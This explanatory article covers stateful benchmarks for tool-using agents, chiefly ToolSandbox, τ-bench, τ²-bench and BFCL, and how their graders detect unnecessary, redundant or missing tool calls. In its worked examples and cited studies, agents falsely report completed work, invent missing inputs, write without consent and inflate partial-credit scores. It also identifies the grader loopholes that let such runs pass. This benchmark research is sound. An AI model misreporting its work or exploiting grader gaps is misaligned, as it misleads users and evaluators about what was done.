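# Stateful simulation benchmarks for tool-using agents and how they detect unnecessary or missing tool calls

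## What is a stateful simulation benchmark, and when is a tool call unnecessary or missing?

A stateful simulation benchmark puts an AI agent in a small artificial world and grades it mainly by what it does to that world. The world may be an online shop with a thousand orders on file, or a phone with a contact list and a switch for mobile data. The agent has tools for acting on the world, and it talks to a user who has a request and is usually played by a second language model. Among the best-known examples are ToolSandbox from Apple, τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench from the company Sierra, and the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). All of them test whether an agent completes its task. Whether a benchmark also catches an unnecessary call, or a needed call that the agent skipped, depends on what its grader checks, which varies considerably between benchmarks.

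### Agents, tools and the world they act on

An agent here is a language model connected to software that carries out actions based on its output. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the developer puts a list of tool descriptions into the model's instructions. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request, usually in the data format JSON, that names a function and supplies its arguments. The software intercepts the request, runs the function and returns the result to the model, which writes its reply to the user.

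Each tool comes with a schema, a formal list of the arguments it accepts. In the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools, a tool definition contains a unique name, an input schema and, optionally, a description in ordinary language. In τ-bench, for example, the schema for the shop's tool for exchanging delivered goods requires an order number, the items being returned, their replacements and a payment method. The tool's description also includes an instruction for the agent to explain the exchange and get an explicit yes first, so the tool list contains some of the shop's rules.

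*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines the resulting loop formally. On each turn, one player either calls a tool or sends a message to the other player. A transition function T: S × A → S × O maps the current state and the action to a new state and an observation, such as a customer record, an error or the other player's message. The state S consists of the world state, which is everything the simulated environment stores, and the history of what each player did and saw. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including its messages, calls, results and state changes.

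A read call only looks something up, while a write call changes the world state. The retail half of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Six of its tools read the database, seven write to it, and two, a calculator and a transfer to a human, do neither. Benchmark designers know which tools write because they build the tools themselves. Outside benchmarks, the distinction can be harder to draw. The Model Context Protocol blog (2026) describes labels that a tool's developer can use to mark it as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat, but stresses that these are hints, which an untrustworthy server can falsify.

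The simulated user follows a script that the agent cannot see. In the original τ-bench, GPT-4 plays the customer, using instructions that specify who the customer is and what they want. The customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls, so if the agent announces a refund, the customer cannot check whether it was issued.

### From matching the call to inspecting the world

Early tests of tool use mostly graded the text of a call. As late as 2025, *Rethinking Stateful Tool Use in Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) described existing benchmarks as focused mainly on single-turn, stateless interactions, in which nothing carries over from one call to the next. A strict grader that takes little compute suits such tests. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) parses the model's call into a syntax tree, so that a program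 can compare the function name and arguments with a reference without running anything. This method scales easily to thousands of functions.

Comparing the text of tool calls can miss failures when calls depend on one another. *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants to send a text message from a phone whose mobile service is off. The agent's call to send the message can be correctly written and still fail with a connection error. The agent has to turn the service on and try again, and if the phone is in low-battery mode, it has to turn that off first. A grader that compares text would accept the first attempt, but one that runs the call and checks the message database would find no message there.

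Different routes can also lead to the same result. An agent may look up the contact before or after it restores the service, or make a wrong call, read the error and recover. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, warns against checking for an exact sequence of calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches the test's designers did not anticipate. Grading the end state avoids this problem. In τ-bench, the conversation can vary and the agent can look things up in any order, as long as the database ends up as expected and the replies contain the information the user needed. But read calls don't change the database, and its final state doesn't show the order of events. ToolSandbox also checks events along the way, with milestones that must happen and minefields that must not.

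Designers must also decide whether to score the agent on a recorded dialogue (off-policy evaluation) or on a conversation that follows from the agent's own moves (on-policy evaluation). In off-policy evaluation, the agent sees the transcript up to some point and makes its next move, then receives the next stretch of the same transcript regardless of that move. Suppose an agent cancels an order when it should have asked which of two orders the customer meant. In the recording, the customer's next line answers the question the agent didn't ask, and both orders still exist. In on-policy evaluation, one order is gone and the agent has to continue from there. This is why Lu and colleagues hold that a recorded dialogue cannot assess an agent on its own policy.

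Recordings have the advantage of giving every model the same words, whereas a simulated user phrases things differently each time and sometimes makes mistakes in its role. Yao and colleagues use this variation by running the same task repeatedly to see how consistently an agent succeeds. The multi-turn part of BFCL falls between the two approaches because it runs calls against a live state but fixes the user's turns in advance. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests with missing information in which the missing piece arrives on the next turn whether or not the agent asked for it.

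### Four moves, and the ways to get them wrong

An agent has to choose the right kind of action before it can get the details of a tool call right. Zhao and colleagues distinguish four classes of action: call a tool, ask, refuse, and seek confirmation.

The agent should call a tool when the tool exists, the agent has the arguments and the rules permit the action. If a required argument is missing and no tool can supply it, the agent should ask the user for it. For example, it doesn't need to ask for a forgotten order number if the customer gives an email address and the shop can search by email. If the necessary tool doesn't exist or the policy forbids the request, the agent should refuse. It should seek confirmation when a write is ready except for the user's approval. Messages that signal none of these decisions go into a residual class.

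Ross and colleagues use a slightly different set, with "answer directly" in place of confirmation. They wrote every question to need a tool, so a direct answer is always a fabrication. They name the alternatives to a call separately because BFCL's tests with irrelevant tools and ToolSandbox's tests with missing information checked only whether the model made a call. That measure doesn't distinguish an agent that asks for the missing detail from one that makes up an answer.

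Confirmation depends on local rules more than the other moves do. Both policies in τ-bench require the agent to list the details of an action and obtain an explicit yes before it updates the database. ToolSandbox has no such requirement, and Lu and colleagues list mandatory confirmation among the problems they leave open. In commercial products, the software around the model often asks for confirmation. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, the most common use of the protocol's tool labels is deciding when to show a confirmation prompt. Whether a given cancellation is proper therefore depends on the setting and can't be judged from the call alone.

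An unwarranted call is one the agent makes when it should have asked, refused or waited for consent. A missing call is one that the task requires but the agent does not make, even if it makes the others. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed retail runs by GPT-4o and attributed 19% of the failures to requests that the agent only partly carried out, such as correcting the address on one order when the customer wanted it corrected on all of them.

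A call to the right tool with the wrong argument is harder to classify. Zhao and colleagues count it as a failure of execution, because the agent chose the right kind of action. But if an agent cancels the wrong order, the database will show one unnecessary cancellation and one missing cancellation.

A redundant call repeats earlier work or adds nothing, usually without changing the state. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) distinguish calls that return no new information relevant to the task from calls that closely match an earlier one in tool, arguments and result. They examined 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a set of long research questions. They found that 82.8% of runs contained at least one call that the agent could have dropped or merged with an adjacent call, and that 68% of all calls were removable in this sense. GAIA's questions require open-ended searches, where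 it is hard to know when to stop, so the rate may not apply to a shop with a few tools. Calls that returned nothing new were the most common kind and the least harmful. Repeated calls were more closely associated with wrong answers, partly because an agent stuck in a loop can reach the call limit before it answers.

Recent work also uses "unnecessary" to describe calls for something the model could have managed by itself. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) sorts cases by whether a given model needs the tool and whether it calls it. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B called the tool without needing it in 38.2% of cases. This sense matters less in a simulated shop, where a model can't know the status of an invented order without looking it up. It still matters for some tasks in ToolSandbox, where larger models tended to supply the coordinates of a famous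 landmark from memory and smaller ones looked them up.

### A shop with one order

Suppose a shop has one customer, Dana, and one pending order, for a kettle, with a delivery address. The agent has three tools: one reads the order, one cancels it and one changes its address. The shop's policy, simplified from the retail policy in τ-bench, allows the agent to cancel only pending orders. The agent must check the status first, and before any write it must state what it is about to do and get a yes. Dana gives her order number and asks the agent to cancel. Here are six ways the run might go.

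| Run | What the agent does | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Looks up the order, describes the cancellation, gets a yes, cancels, tells Dana | None |
| No consent | Looks up the order and cancels it at once, then tells Dana | Unwarranted write call; the right move was to seek confirmation |
| Triple look-up | Looks up the order three times in a row, then continues as in the correct run | Two redundant read calls |
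| False report | Looks up the order, gets a yes, makes no further call, tells Dana it has cancelled the order | Missing write call, and a false statement |
| Extra change | Does everything in the correct run, but also changes the delivery address | Unwarranted write call, which Dana neither requested nor approved |
| Forbidden cancellation | Gets a yes and cancels, although this shop does not allow cancellation of engraved goods and the kettle is engraved | Unwarranted write call; the right move was to refuse |

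Dana's request in the second row does not count as consent, because the policy requires her to say yes after she has heard the details. The details can matter to her, since a refund in τ-bench's shop takes five to seven business days unless the customer paid by gift card. In the last row, her consent would make no difference, because she cannot waive the shop's rule.

The extra look-ups are redundant because only the agent can change the order in this simulation, so the second and third must return the same result as the first. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the simulated user can change settings on a mock phone, so a second check may be necessary. The false report involves two faults, the missing cancellation call and the false claim about it. An agent that forgets the cancellation but makes no claim about it commits only the first.

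Unnecessary and missing tool calls both cause harm. In a simulated trading task that Zhao and colleagues describe, the benchmark had removed the tool for placing orders. xLAM-2-8b, an open model trained for tool calling, called it anyway, then called it again once the tool was restored, which left a duplicate share order. Redundant calls mostly waste money and time, and the waste compounds because, as Ye and colleagues point out, each result stays in the model's context and is processed again on every later turn. A missing call leaves the work undone, and the user may not find out. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that tells the user "Your flight has been booked", when the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation. Reducing one error can easily increase the other. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found that prompts meant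 to discourage unnecessary calls also suppressed necessary ones. A single model can also make both errors, as GPT-5.5 does in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), and an overall accuracy score would hide this.

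## How does ToolSandbox run and score a conversation?

ToolSandbox simulates a phone and scores an agent on both events during the conversation and the phone's final state. Apple released the benchmark in August 2024, and Lu and colleagues published their paper on it in the Findings of NAACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference. It has 1,032 test scenarios and 34 tools in 11 domains, which range from contacts, messages and reminders to weather, stocks and holidays. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (Hwang, Xuan and Kim, 2026) ran nine open-weight models on it to test whether a stored record of past tool use helps an agent choose its next tool.

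A scenario specifies the initial world state, the opening messages, the tools available to the agent, and the milestones and minefields. Lu and colleagues created many of the scenarios by varying a task's tool list in eight ways. Four versions differ in how many unneeded tools they include as distractions: none, three, ten or all the rest. The other four make the tool documentation less helpful, for example by renaming `send_message` to `messages_0`. Every category total in the paper is a multiple of eight, so there are probably 129 distinct tasks with eight versions each.

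### The phone, the message log and the three roles

ToolSandbox keeps its whole state in one object, the Execution Context, which contains the conversation record and the databases behind the tools, such as the contact list and the phone's settings. The program saves a snapshot of both at every turn (each message is a turn). The agent can change the Execution Context only by calling a tool. When a tool runs, the program also saves its name, inputs and output as a "tool trace", so the grader can check calls that read the databases without changing them.

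Three roles take part: the user, the agent and the execution environment, which runs the tools. Each message has a sender, a recipient, content and a list of the roles that can see it. Whoever received the last message speaks next. All messages go into a single log, the message bus, but by default each role sees only the messages it sent or received. If the agent calls a tool and gets an error, the user learns of it only if the agent mentions it.

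ToolSandbox converts the agent's JSON request into a few lines of Python. The execution environment runs them in an interactive console and sends back the output. If the code raises an error, the agent receives the error message and can try something else.

GPT-4o plays the user, following a three-part prompt. The first part gives the goal and general instructions for the role. In one scenario, the goal is to have the agent postpone the user's next reminder to 5 PM tomorrow. Lu and colleagues found that a goal alone was often not enough. When the agent asked for more detail about the reminder, the simulated user made up a doctor's appointment.

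The second part, the knowledge boundary, prevents this by telling the simulated user what it knows and what it must not reveal. Here it gives the real text of the reminder, which is about buying a dress, and tells the simulated user not to leak it and that it has no further information. The simulated user can then recognise the right reminder without helping the agent find it. The third part is a demonstration, a short sample dialogue that only the simulated user sees. Both additions reduced the simulator's errors but did not eliminate them.

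Two of the general instructions affect what the benchmark can test. One tells the simulated user to let the agent turn off low-battery mode and to turn on cellular service, wifi or location service if the task needs them, so an agent that asks permission to change these settings will get it. The other tells the simulated user to end the conversation once the agent has completed the task, even if the user lacks the information to verify the result. An agent that falsely reports success can therefore end the conversation early, and the grader has to detect the missing work. The simulated user is also told to give up if the agent hasn't completed the task after five tries.

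### A text message from a phone with no service

Four settings determine which tools work. Sending a message requires cellular service, tools that contact outside web services require wifi, and tools that use the phone's position require location service. While low-battery mode is on, the agent cannot turn on any of the other three. Lu and colleagues call this a nested state dependency, because the agent must change one setting before it can change another.

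Suppose the user asks the agent to text a friend while cellular service is off and low-battery mode is on. The user mentions neither setting. A successful run might go like this:

1. The agent calls `send_message` and gets a connection error.
2. It tries to turn on cellular service and gets a permission error.
3. It turns off low-battery mode.
4. It turns on cellular service, this time successfully.
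5. It calls `send_message` again, and the message goes through.

The agent has to work backwards from the errors while remembering its original task. An agent with a tool for checking the cellular status could check it before trying to send, but nothing in the request suggests that it should. The agent learns something new from each failed call in steps 1 and 2, so those calls are not redundant. A third attempt to send the message before changing any setting would be redundant.

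Models often lose track of the steps in such a sequence. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 dealt with low-battery mode and then asked for the phone's location without first turning on location service. Even when Hwang and colleagues gave agents the correct next tool at every turn, some runs failed because the agent gave up without making a necessary call or called a tool before its prerequisites were in place.

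Some models can also make parallel calls, sending several in one message before seeing any results. This saves time when the calls are independent, such as weather lookups for two cities. But if the agent turns on cellular service and sends a text in the same message, the text may go out before the service is on. On a real phone, the outcome could depend on timing. ToolSandbox removes this element of luck with a rule that Lu and colleagues call Murphy's Law, which makes the dependent call fail if the execution environment detects that the order of two parallel calls could matter. The agent can still retry that call on a later turn. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus sent dependent calls in parallel often enough that they did worse on state dependencies than some smaller models.

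### From database rows to a score

The text-message task also illustrates the scoring. Lu and colleagues describe a version in which cellular service is off but low-battery mode isn't in the way. It has four milestones:

- **Service:** the settings database must show cellular service as on.
- **Lookup:** the agent must call `search_contacts` with the correct arguments, either before or after the service milestone.
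- **Send:** the agent must call `send_message` with the correct arguments, after both the service and lookup milestones.
- **Message:** the messaging database must contain a message with exactly the right phone number and roughly the right text, after the send milestone.

These milestones form a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of points connected by one-way arrows that never form a loop. An arrow from one milestone to another means the first must happen before the second. Here, service and lookup each have an arrow to send, and send has an arrow to message. No arrow connects service and lookup, so the agent can do them in either order.

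The grader first measures how well a snapshot of the world matches a milestone. A milestone specifies one or more target rows in a database and, for each column, a similarity function that returns a value from 0 to 1. A switch such as cellular service needs an exact match. For the text of a message, the grader can use ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. For a tool call, it can compare syntax trees, as BFCL does.

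The grader combines the column similarities with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. If there are several rows, it pairs each row in the snapshot with a row in the target to maximize the geometric mean across the pairs. The result is the similarity between the milestone and the snapshot.

Suppose the expected text is "running ten minutes late" and the agent sends "running about ten minutes late" to the right number. All four expected words appear in order, so recall is 1, and they make up four of the five words sent, so precision is 0.8. The ROUGE-L score combines the two and comes to 0.89. The phone number scores 1, so the message milestone scores √(1 × 0.89) = 0.94. If the agent sends the expected text to the wrong number, the milestone scores √(0 × 1) = 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5.

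The grader then decides which snapshot to use for each milestone. It considers every assignment that respects the arrows in the graph and keeps the one with the highest average similarity. With m milestones v₁ to vₘ, and f(vᵢ) for the snapshot assigned to milestone vᵢ, the score before minefields is

score₊ = max over f of (1/m) × [sim(v₁, f(v₁)) + … + sim(vₘ, f(vₘ))].

Here is a clean run, in which the user asks the agent to tell Priya that they are running ten minutes late.

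| Snapshot | What has just happened | Milestone matched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user makes the request | |
| 2 | The agent calls `search_contacts` for Priya | |
| 3 | The environment returns her number | Lookup |
| 4 | The agent calls `send_message` | |
| 5 | The environment returns a connection error | |
| 6 | The agent calls the tool that turns on cellular service | |
| 7 | The environment confirms the change | Service |
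| 8 | The agent calls `send_message` again | |
| 9 | The environment confirms that the message went out | Send |
| 10 | The agent tells the user | Message |

All four similarities are 1, so the score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1. The failed attempt to send the message doesn't lower the score. It can't match the send milestone because it came before the service was on, so the grader matches the second attempt instead. The message is in the database at snapshot 9 and still there at snapshot 10, so the last milestone has a match after the send.

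Now suppose the agent skips the lookup and asks the user for Priya's number, which the user knows. Everything else goes as before. The lookup milestone scores 0, so the run scores (1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75, even though Priya receives the message. It's debatable whether the agent should lose a quarter of its score, since it did what the user wanted but asked the user for something it could have found itself.

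An extra harmless lookup doesn't change the score. If the agent also checks the weather between snapshots 3 and 4, the run contains two more snapshots, but the grader can ignore them and the score is still 1. Lu and colleagues deliberately leave efficiency out of the milestones and report the number of turns separately.

An agent can still earn partial credit after a more serious omission. Suppose it turns on the service but never tries to send the message again, then tells the user that the message was sent. The service and lookup milestones each score 1. The message milestone scores 0, and so does the send milestone, because the only attempt came before the service was on. The overall score is 0.5. The milestone scores show how far the agent got, which helps a developer find the fault. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o ran out of turns before finishing a task, but the milestones showed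 that it had fixed the phone's settings and requested the current location.

Partial credit can let a failed run count as a success when researchers apply a pass mark. Hwang and colleagues count any score above 0.55 as a success, so the run with the false report about Priya's message narrowly fails. But suppose that low-battery mode had also been on, and that the scenario had a fifth milestone for turning it off. An agent that dealt with both settings, found the number and then falsely reported success would match three of the five milestones. Its score would be 0.6, and the run would count as a success although no message was sent. The penalty for a missing call therefore depends on how many other milestones the scenario has.

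*SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by scoring the outcome more strictly. It adapts ToolSandbox for models that choose each action from a menu, and scores a run 1 when it reaches the full goal state without triggering a minefield. It also drops ToolSandbox's checks on the wording of the agent's final acknowledgement.

### Minefields

Milestones mostly detect missing calls, while minefields detect calls the agent should not have made. The grader matches minefields to snapshots in the same way as milestones and then combines the two scores:

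score = score₊ × 1 if the minefield score is 0, and score₊ × 0 otherwise.

Lu and colleagues use minefields mainly in scenarios where they have removed a tool that the task needs, so the agent should recognise that it can't finish. In their main example, the agent can't get the current time but does have `timestamp_diff`, a tool that calculates the interval between two times. If the user asks how long it is until a future date, the agent would have to guess the current time to use the tool. They therefore make any call to `timestamp_diff` a minefield. GPT-4 made up the current time and called the tool, so it scored 0 for the run.

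The call to `timestamp_diff` reads and calculates but doesn't change any database records, so a grader that compared only the final world state with the expected one would have missed it. ToolSandbox detects the call because the tool trace records it and the scenario's author had predicted it.

Touching a minefield is penalized much more harshly than missing a call. An agent that skips one of four milestones can still earn up to three quarters of the full score, but an agent that touches one minefield scores zero. Any similarity above zero counts as touching it. That works well for a forbidden tool, but it would be risky for a minefield that checked the wording of a message with ROUGE-L, because two unrelated messages may share a common word.

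A minefield also doesn't show whether the agent avoided the call for the right reason. A model that rarely calls tools will avoid `timestamp_diff` even if it doesn't recognise that the time is missing. Lu and colleagues observed that some weak models did well on these scenarios for this reason, and describe the result as a side effect rather than a strength.

### What the score can miss

The grader detects only the errors that someone has written a check for. If an agent sends Priya's message and then deletes one of the user's reminders, the four milestones still match and the score is still 1. Nobody expected the agent to change reminders, so no minefield covers them.

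Because a milestone can match any snapshot, the grader can also miss a duplicate call. Suppose the agent in the clean run sends Priya the same message again after snapshot 10. By the published formula, the duplicate doesn't lower the score. The message milestone already had a perfect match at snapshot 10, when the database contained one correct message. The grader takes the highest average it can find, so it can keep that match regardless of how similar it would rate a database with two messages.

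The result is less clear if the agent makes both calls in parallel and both messages first appear in the same snapshot. The published formula covers snapshots with the same number of rows as the target, but it doesn't specify how to treat an extra row.

To catch unwanted changes in ToolSandbox, an author can add a guardrail check, which tests whether a particular database changed between two milestones. For the duplicate text, the author could add a fifth milestone for the agent's final reply to the user, with a guardrail on the messaging database between the message milestone and that reply. If the agent sent the second text before its final reply, the guardrail would score 0, and the geometric mean would bring the fifth milestone's score to 0 as well. The run would then score 4/5, or 0.8, which is still a success by the cutoff of Hwang and colleagues.

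Whether even this guardrail catches the duplicate message depends on how the grader handles the extra row. If the grader accepts a database with two messages as a perfect match for a target with one, it could match the message milestone to the snapshot after the duplicate instead of the one before it. The guardrail would then cover only the period from the duplicate to the reply, and would find no change. If the grader rejects the extra row, it has to use the earlier snapshot, and the guardrail catches the duplicate. A minefield for the second message would be a stronger check, since triggering it would reduce the whole score to 0.

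The same freedom means that an agent can get credit for work it later undoes. If it creates a reminder and then deletes it, a milestone for the reminder can still match the snapshot taken before the deletion. Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026), in *PartHackBench*, measured how much this kind of scoring can inflate results, using their own small simulated environment instead of ToolSandbox. They prompted a DeepSeek model to produce runs that ended with the same goals satisfied as an honest run but collected as much credit as possible along the way. One of their graders scored each run by the highest progress it reached at any point. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave the manipulated runs an average of 0.252 more credit than the honest ones, across the 15 tasks that had a valid pair of runs.

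That experiment doesn't show how often an agent would undo its own work without being told to, and Yang and colleagues make no claim about that. But ToolSandbox is more lenient than their grader in that it can credit each milestone at a different moment, as long as the order is right. Their grader uses the single moment when the most goals were satisfied.

Grading only the final state would catch the deleted reminder, but it could also fail a reasonable run. An agent might turn off low-battery mode, send the message and then turn the mode back on, as a considerate assistant arguably would. This run would fail a final-state check that expected low-battery mode to be off. The basic scoring formula lets both temporary steps and lasting results match any snapshot. This makes sense for a step like turning off low-battery mode, but much less sense for a result the user wants to last, such as a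 reminder.

A lucky guess can also pass. In one of the paper's examples, the user wanted a reminder to buy chocolate milk at a particular Whole Foods. The search returned several locations, and GPT-4o picked the first one without asking which the user meant. It should have asked, even if the first location was the right one. But a milestone that checks only the reminder's latitude and longitude would have matched a correct guess, unless another milestone checked that GPT-4o asked the question.

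A required step can create the opposite problem by penalising an agent that didn't need it. Lu and colleagues say that agents may do conversions without a tool, and that the conversion tools exist so that they don't have to. Yet 56 of the milestones involve the unit conversion tool. If such a milestone requires a call to the tool, an agent that correctly converts miles to kilometres by itself would lose credit for skipping an unnecessary call.

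Because ToolSandbox mostly doesn't penalize extra calls, an agent can also improve its score by making more of them. Hwang and colleagues added one instruction telling the agent not to give up or give a final answer until it had tried the available tools. Average ToolSandbox scores rose for all three models they tested. The increases were statistically significant for gpt-oss-20b (0.579 to 0.645) and gemma-4-E4B-it (0.588 to 0.621), but not for Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. In the scenarios that went from failure to success, the agents made roughly two to three times as many tool calls as before. Some of those calls clearly helped the agents complete tasks they had previously failed, but the score doesn't measure how many of the others were unnecessary.

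### The cost of writing the checks

Adding another milestone, minefield or guardrail could close many of these gaps, but people have to write each one by hand. Two specialists at Apple produced the scenarios. One wrote the tasks and their checks, and the other played the agent, seeing the same messages a model would, to test whether each task was feasible and its checks were fair. They then ran at least four rounds of tests with several models to see how the checks handled correct and incorrect runs.

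ToolSandbox builds complicated scenarios out of simple ones to limit the work of creating them. The first version might be a request for a reminder with the exact time and coordinates, which needs a single call and has an obvious milestone. The next version says "tomorrow" and names a shop, so the agent has to look up the date and the location. Another turns the wifi off, and another removes the tool that gives the current time. Each version needs only a few new checks, and a version that only rephrases the request can reuse the old ones.

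ToolSandbox also keeps its set of tools small. Each domain has at least one general search tool that accepts every search field and returns all the relevant information. Questions about humidity and the lowest temperature both use the same weather search, so an author has fewer alternative routes to anticipate. Most calls that change the state don't need their own milestone, since the author can check the database instead. The paper's count of milestones by tool doesn't include `send_message`, though the four-milestone example uses it.

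Lu and colleagues acknowledge that writing milestones still takes deep knowledge of the tools and many rounds of revision, particularly for intermediate steps that every successful run must include. They say this limits how far the benchmark can grow, and suggest that a simpler or fully automatic way of identifying milestones and minefields could be key to expanding it.

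## How do other benchmarks check the state an agent leaves behind?

ToolSandbox's milestones take a lot of work because they describe events during a run. Most other stateful benchmarks look mainly at the state that remains afterwards, so their designers have to decide what that state should be and how much of it to check. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) borrows two terms from program specification. The postcondition is the change the user asked for, and the frame condition is that everything else stays the same. A missing write breaks the postcondition, an extra write breaks the frame condition, and a write to the wrong record breaks both, but a read call can't break either.

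### τ-bench: one goal database

Each τ-bench task includes a list of the write calls that would complete it. Making those calls on a fresh copy of the database produces the goal state. The grader compares the agent's final database with this goal database and searches the agent's replies for required facts, such as the amount of a refund. Yao and colleagues define the reward as

r = r_action × r_output,

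where r_action is the result of the database comparison and r_output is the result of the search. Each is either 0 or 1, so an agent that makes two of three requested changes gets nothing.

Comparing the final database with the goal database checks both the postcondition (what should change) and the frame condition (what should stay the same). The goal database already contains the records that should stay the same, so nobody has to list them. If the agent cancels the right order but also changes another customer's address, the databases differ and the run fails.

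Despite its name, r_action in τ-bench is 1 whenever the final database is identical to the goal database. The listed calls only define the goal, so even the writes can come in a different order if they lead to the same result. In the ToolSandbox paper, Lu and colleagues describe τ-bench as requiring one fixed sequence of actions, but the τ-bench paper doesn't support that description.

τ²-bench kept the database check, which can miss writes made in the wrong order. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) audited 1,368 of its retail trials and found three in which the agent updated an address later than the shop's policy required. All three earned the full reward because the final database matched the expected one.

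Yao and colleagues wrote the simulated user's instructions in τ-bench so that only one final database would be correct under the domain's rules. Otherwise, the database comparison could fail a good run. For instance, if a customer doesn't mind which of two cards receives a refund, the agent can reasonably pick either one, but only one will match the expected database. The instructions therefore have to give the customer a preference.

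*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) still uses this design, adapting τ-bench's setting to agents that build a small on-screen form for the user to fill in. Its 1,000 tasks leave out an average of 4.8 arguments per action, which the agent has to look up or ask for. A session passes only if the resulting database exactly matches the reference, so each omitted argument still has one correct value.

### τ²-bench: a user who can also act

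The airline and retail domains of τ²-bench work much as they did in τ-bench. In the new telecom domain, the agent has 13 tools for the phone company's records, and the simulated user has 30 tools for operating a faulty phone, half of which change the phone's state. The agent can enable roaming on the customer's line, but only the user can turn off airplane mode. A necessary call may therefore be missing because the agent never told the user to make it.

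Barres and colleagues generate the telecom tasks from small parts, each with three kinds of function. An initialization function creates a fault, for example by turning on airplane mode. A solution function fixes it, and an assertion function tests the result, for example by checking that the phone has service. Combining parts from 15 groups gives 2,285 tasks, and the standard benchmark uses 114 of them. A program verifies that the assertions hold after all the solution calls and that the task remains unsolved until then. If the agent and user follow the intended solution but leave out a step, an assertion will fail.

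τ²-bench has five kinds of check, and each task specifies which ones count. Two come from τ-bench: the database comparison and the search for required facts. Status assertions test particular conditions in the final world state. Natural-language assertions describe something that should be true of the conversation, such as that the agent diagnosed the problem. Action matching tests whether each call in the reference solution appears somewhere in the trajectory.

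| Domain | What counts towards the reward |
|---|---|
| Airline | The final database and the facts the agent had to communicate |
| Retail | The final database and, depending on the source, required facts or natural-language assertions for some tasks |
| Telecom | Status assertions only |
| Banking (added later) | The final database for most tasks, required actions for the rest |

Papers describe the second check in retail differently. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* lists natural-language assertions for some tasks, while *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) lists the same two checks for retail as for airline. The task files may have changed between versions.

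Barres and colleagues report that action matching doesn't affect the reward in telecom, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports the same for airline and retail. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a UK government version of the benchmark's software, describes scoring that also requires airline and telecom runs to make all the correct tool calls. Yet its telecom score for GPT-5 is 93.9%, close to the 95.8% on the official leaderboard, so either the description is imprecise or the extra requirement rarely changes whether a run passes.

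The choice of check matters most in telecom, where different fixes can leave a working phone with different settings. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) examined 170 telecom runs that the simulated user ended. Of these, 114 earned the full reward even though the database didn't match the reference. A whole-database comparison would have failed all 114, including any in which the agent had fixed the phone another way.

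Assertions impose a weaker frame condition, because an extra call fails only if it disturbs something they test. Suppose airplane mode is the customer's only problem, and the agent also enables roaming, which the customer doesn't need. An assertion that the phone has service will still hold. But if the user toggles airplane mode twice, it is on again and the phone has no service, so the assertion fails. Action matching would accept this second run, because the necessary toggle appears in the trajectory.

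In most banking tasks, the grader replays the required actions to produce the expected database, as in τ-bench. Inspect Evals reports that the original software has no table for reports of interest discrepancies, so the tool for filing one stores nothing. The maintainers of the UK version added the table and say that scoring is unaffected, because the same code builds both databases. That is true if the agent files the report, but if it doesn't, the two databases in the original still match and the comparison can't detect the missing call.

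### BFCL: a comparison after every turn

The multi-turn part of BFCL has 200 basic conversations and uses eight simulated services, including a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service. Each of the pre-written user turns comes with a list of reference calls. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, read the checker's source code and describe how it grades a turn:

1. It runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another.
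2. It compares the public attributes of the two copies, and the turn fails if any of them differ.
3. It checks that every result returned by the reference calls also appears among the results the model has received so far, in any order.

A turn also fails if the reference contains calls and the model makes none. The conversation passes only if every turn passes. *Switchcraft* (2026) points out that a model therefore gets no credit for repairing an earlier mistake. For example, a model that deletes the wrong file on one turn and restores it on the next fails, though it would pass a check that compared only final states.

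The third step lets BFCL detect some missing reads. Suppose the user asks for a share price, and the reference looks it up. A database comparison can't show whether the model also looked it up. τ-bench can check that the right price appears in the reply, but a lucky guess would pass. BFCL requires the price to appear among the model's tool results.

BFCL does not penalize extra reads unless the model makes so many calls that it reaches the step limit. *Critical-State RL* (2026), which uses BFCL to study how to train agents, likewise reports that the evaluator penalizes extra writes and missing calls but not read-only queries. However, the evaluator does not penalize an extra write if the model undoes it within the same turn, for instance by deleting a file and recreating it. The source code includes a check on the order of calls, but the maintainers have disabled it.

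The comparison also misses writes that change only private attributes, such as the file system's current directory. If the model moves to the wrong directory, the turn can still pass, and the mistake shows up only if a later call depends on the current directory, such as one that creates a file there.

BFCL's scripted user can't answer questions, so a model that stops to ask for consent leaves the work undone and fails the turn. Kovalenko and Redchych count 734 reference turns in the basic category. In 322 of them, the reference takes a step they class as destructive without asking first, such as deleting something, sending a message or placing an order. τ-bench's database comparison, by contrast, doesn't detect whether the agent asked for confirmation.

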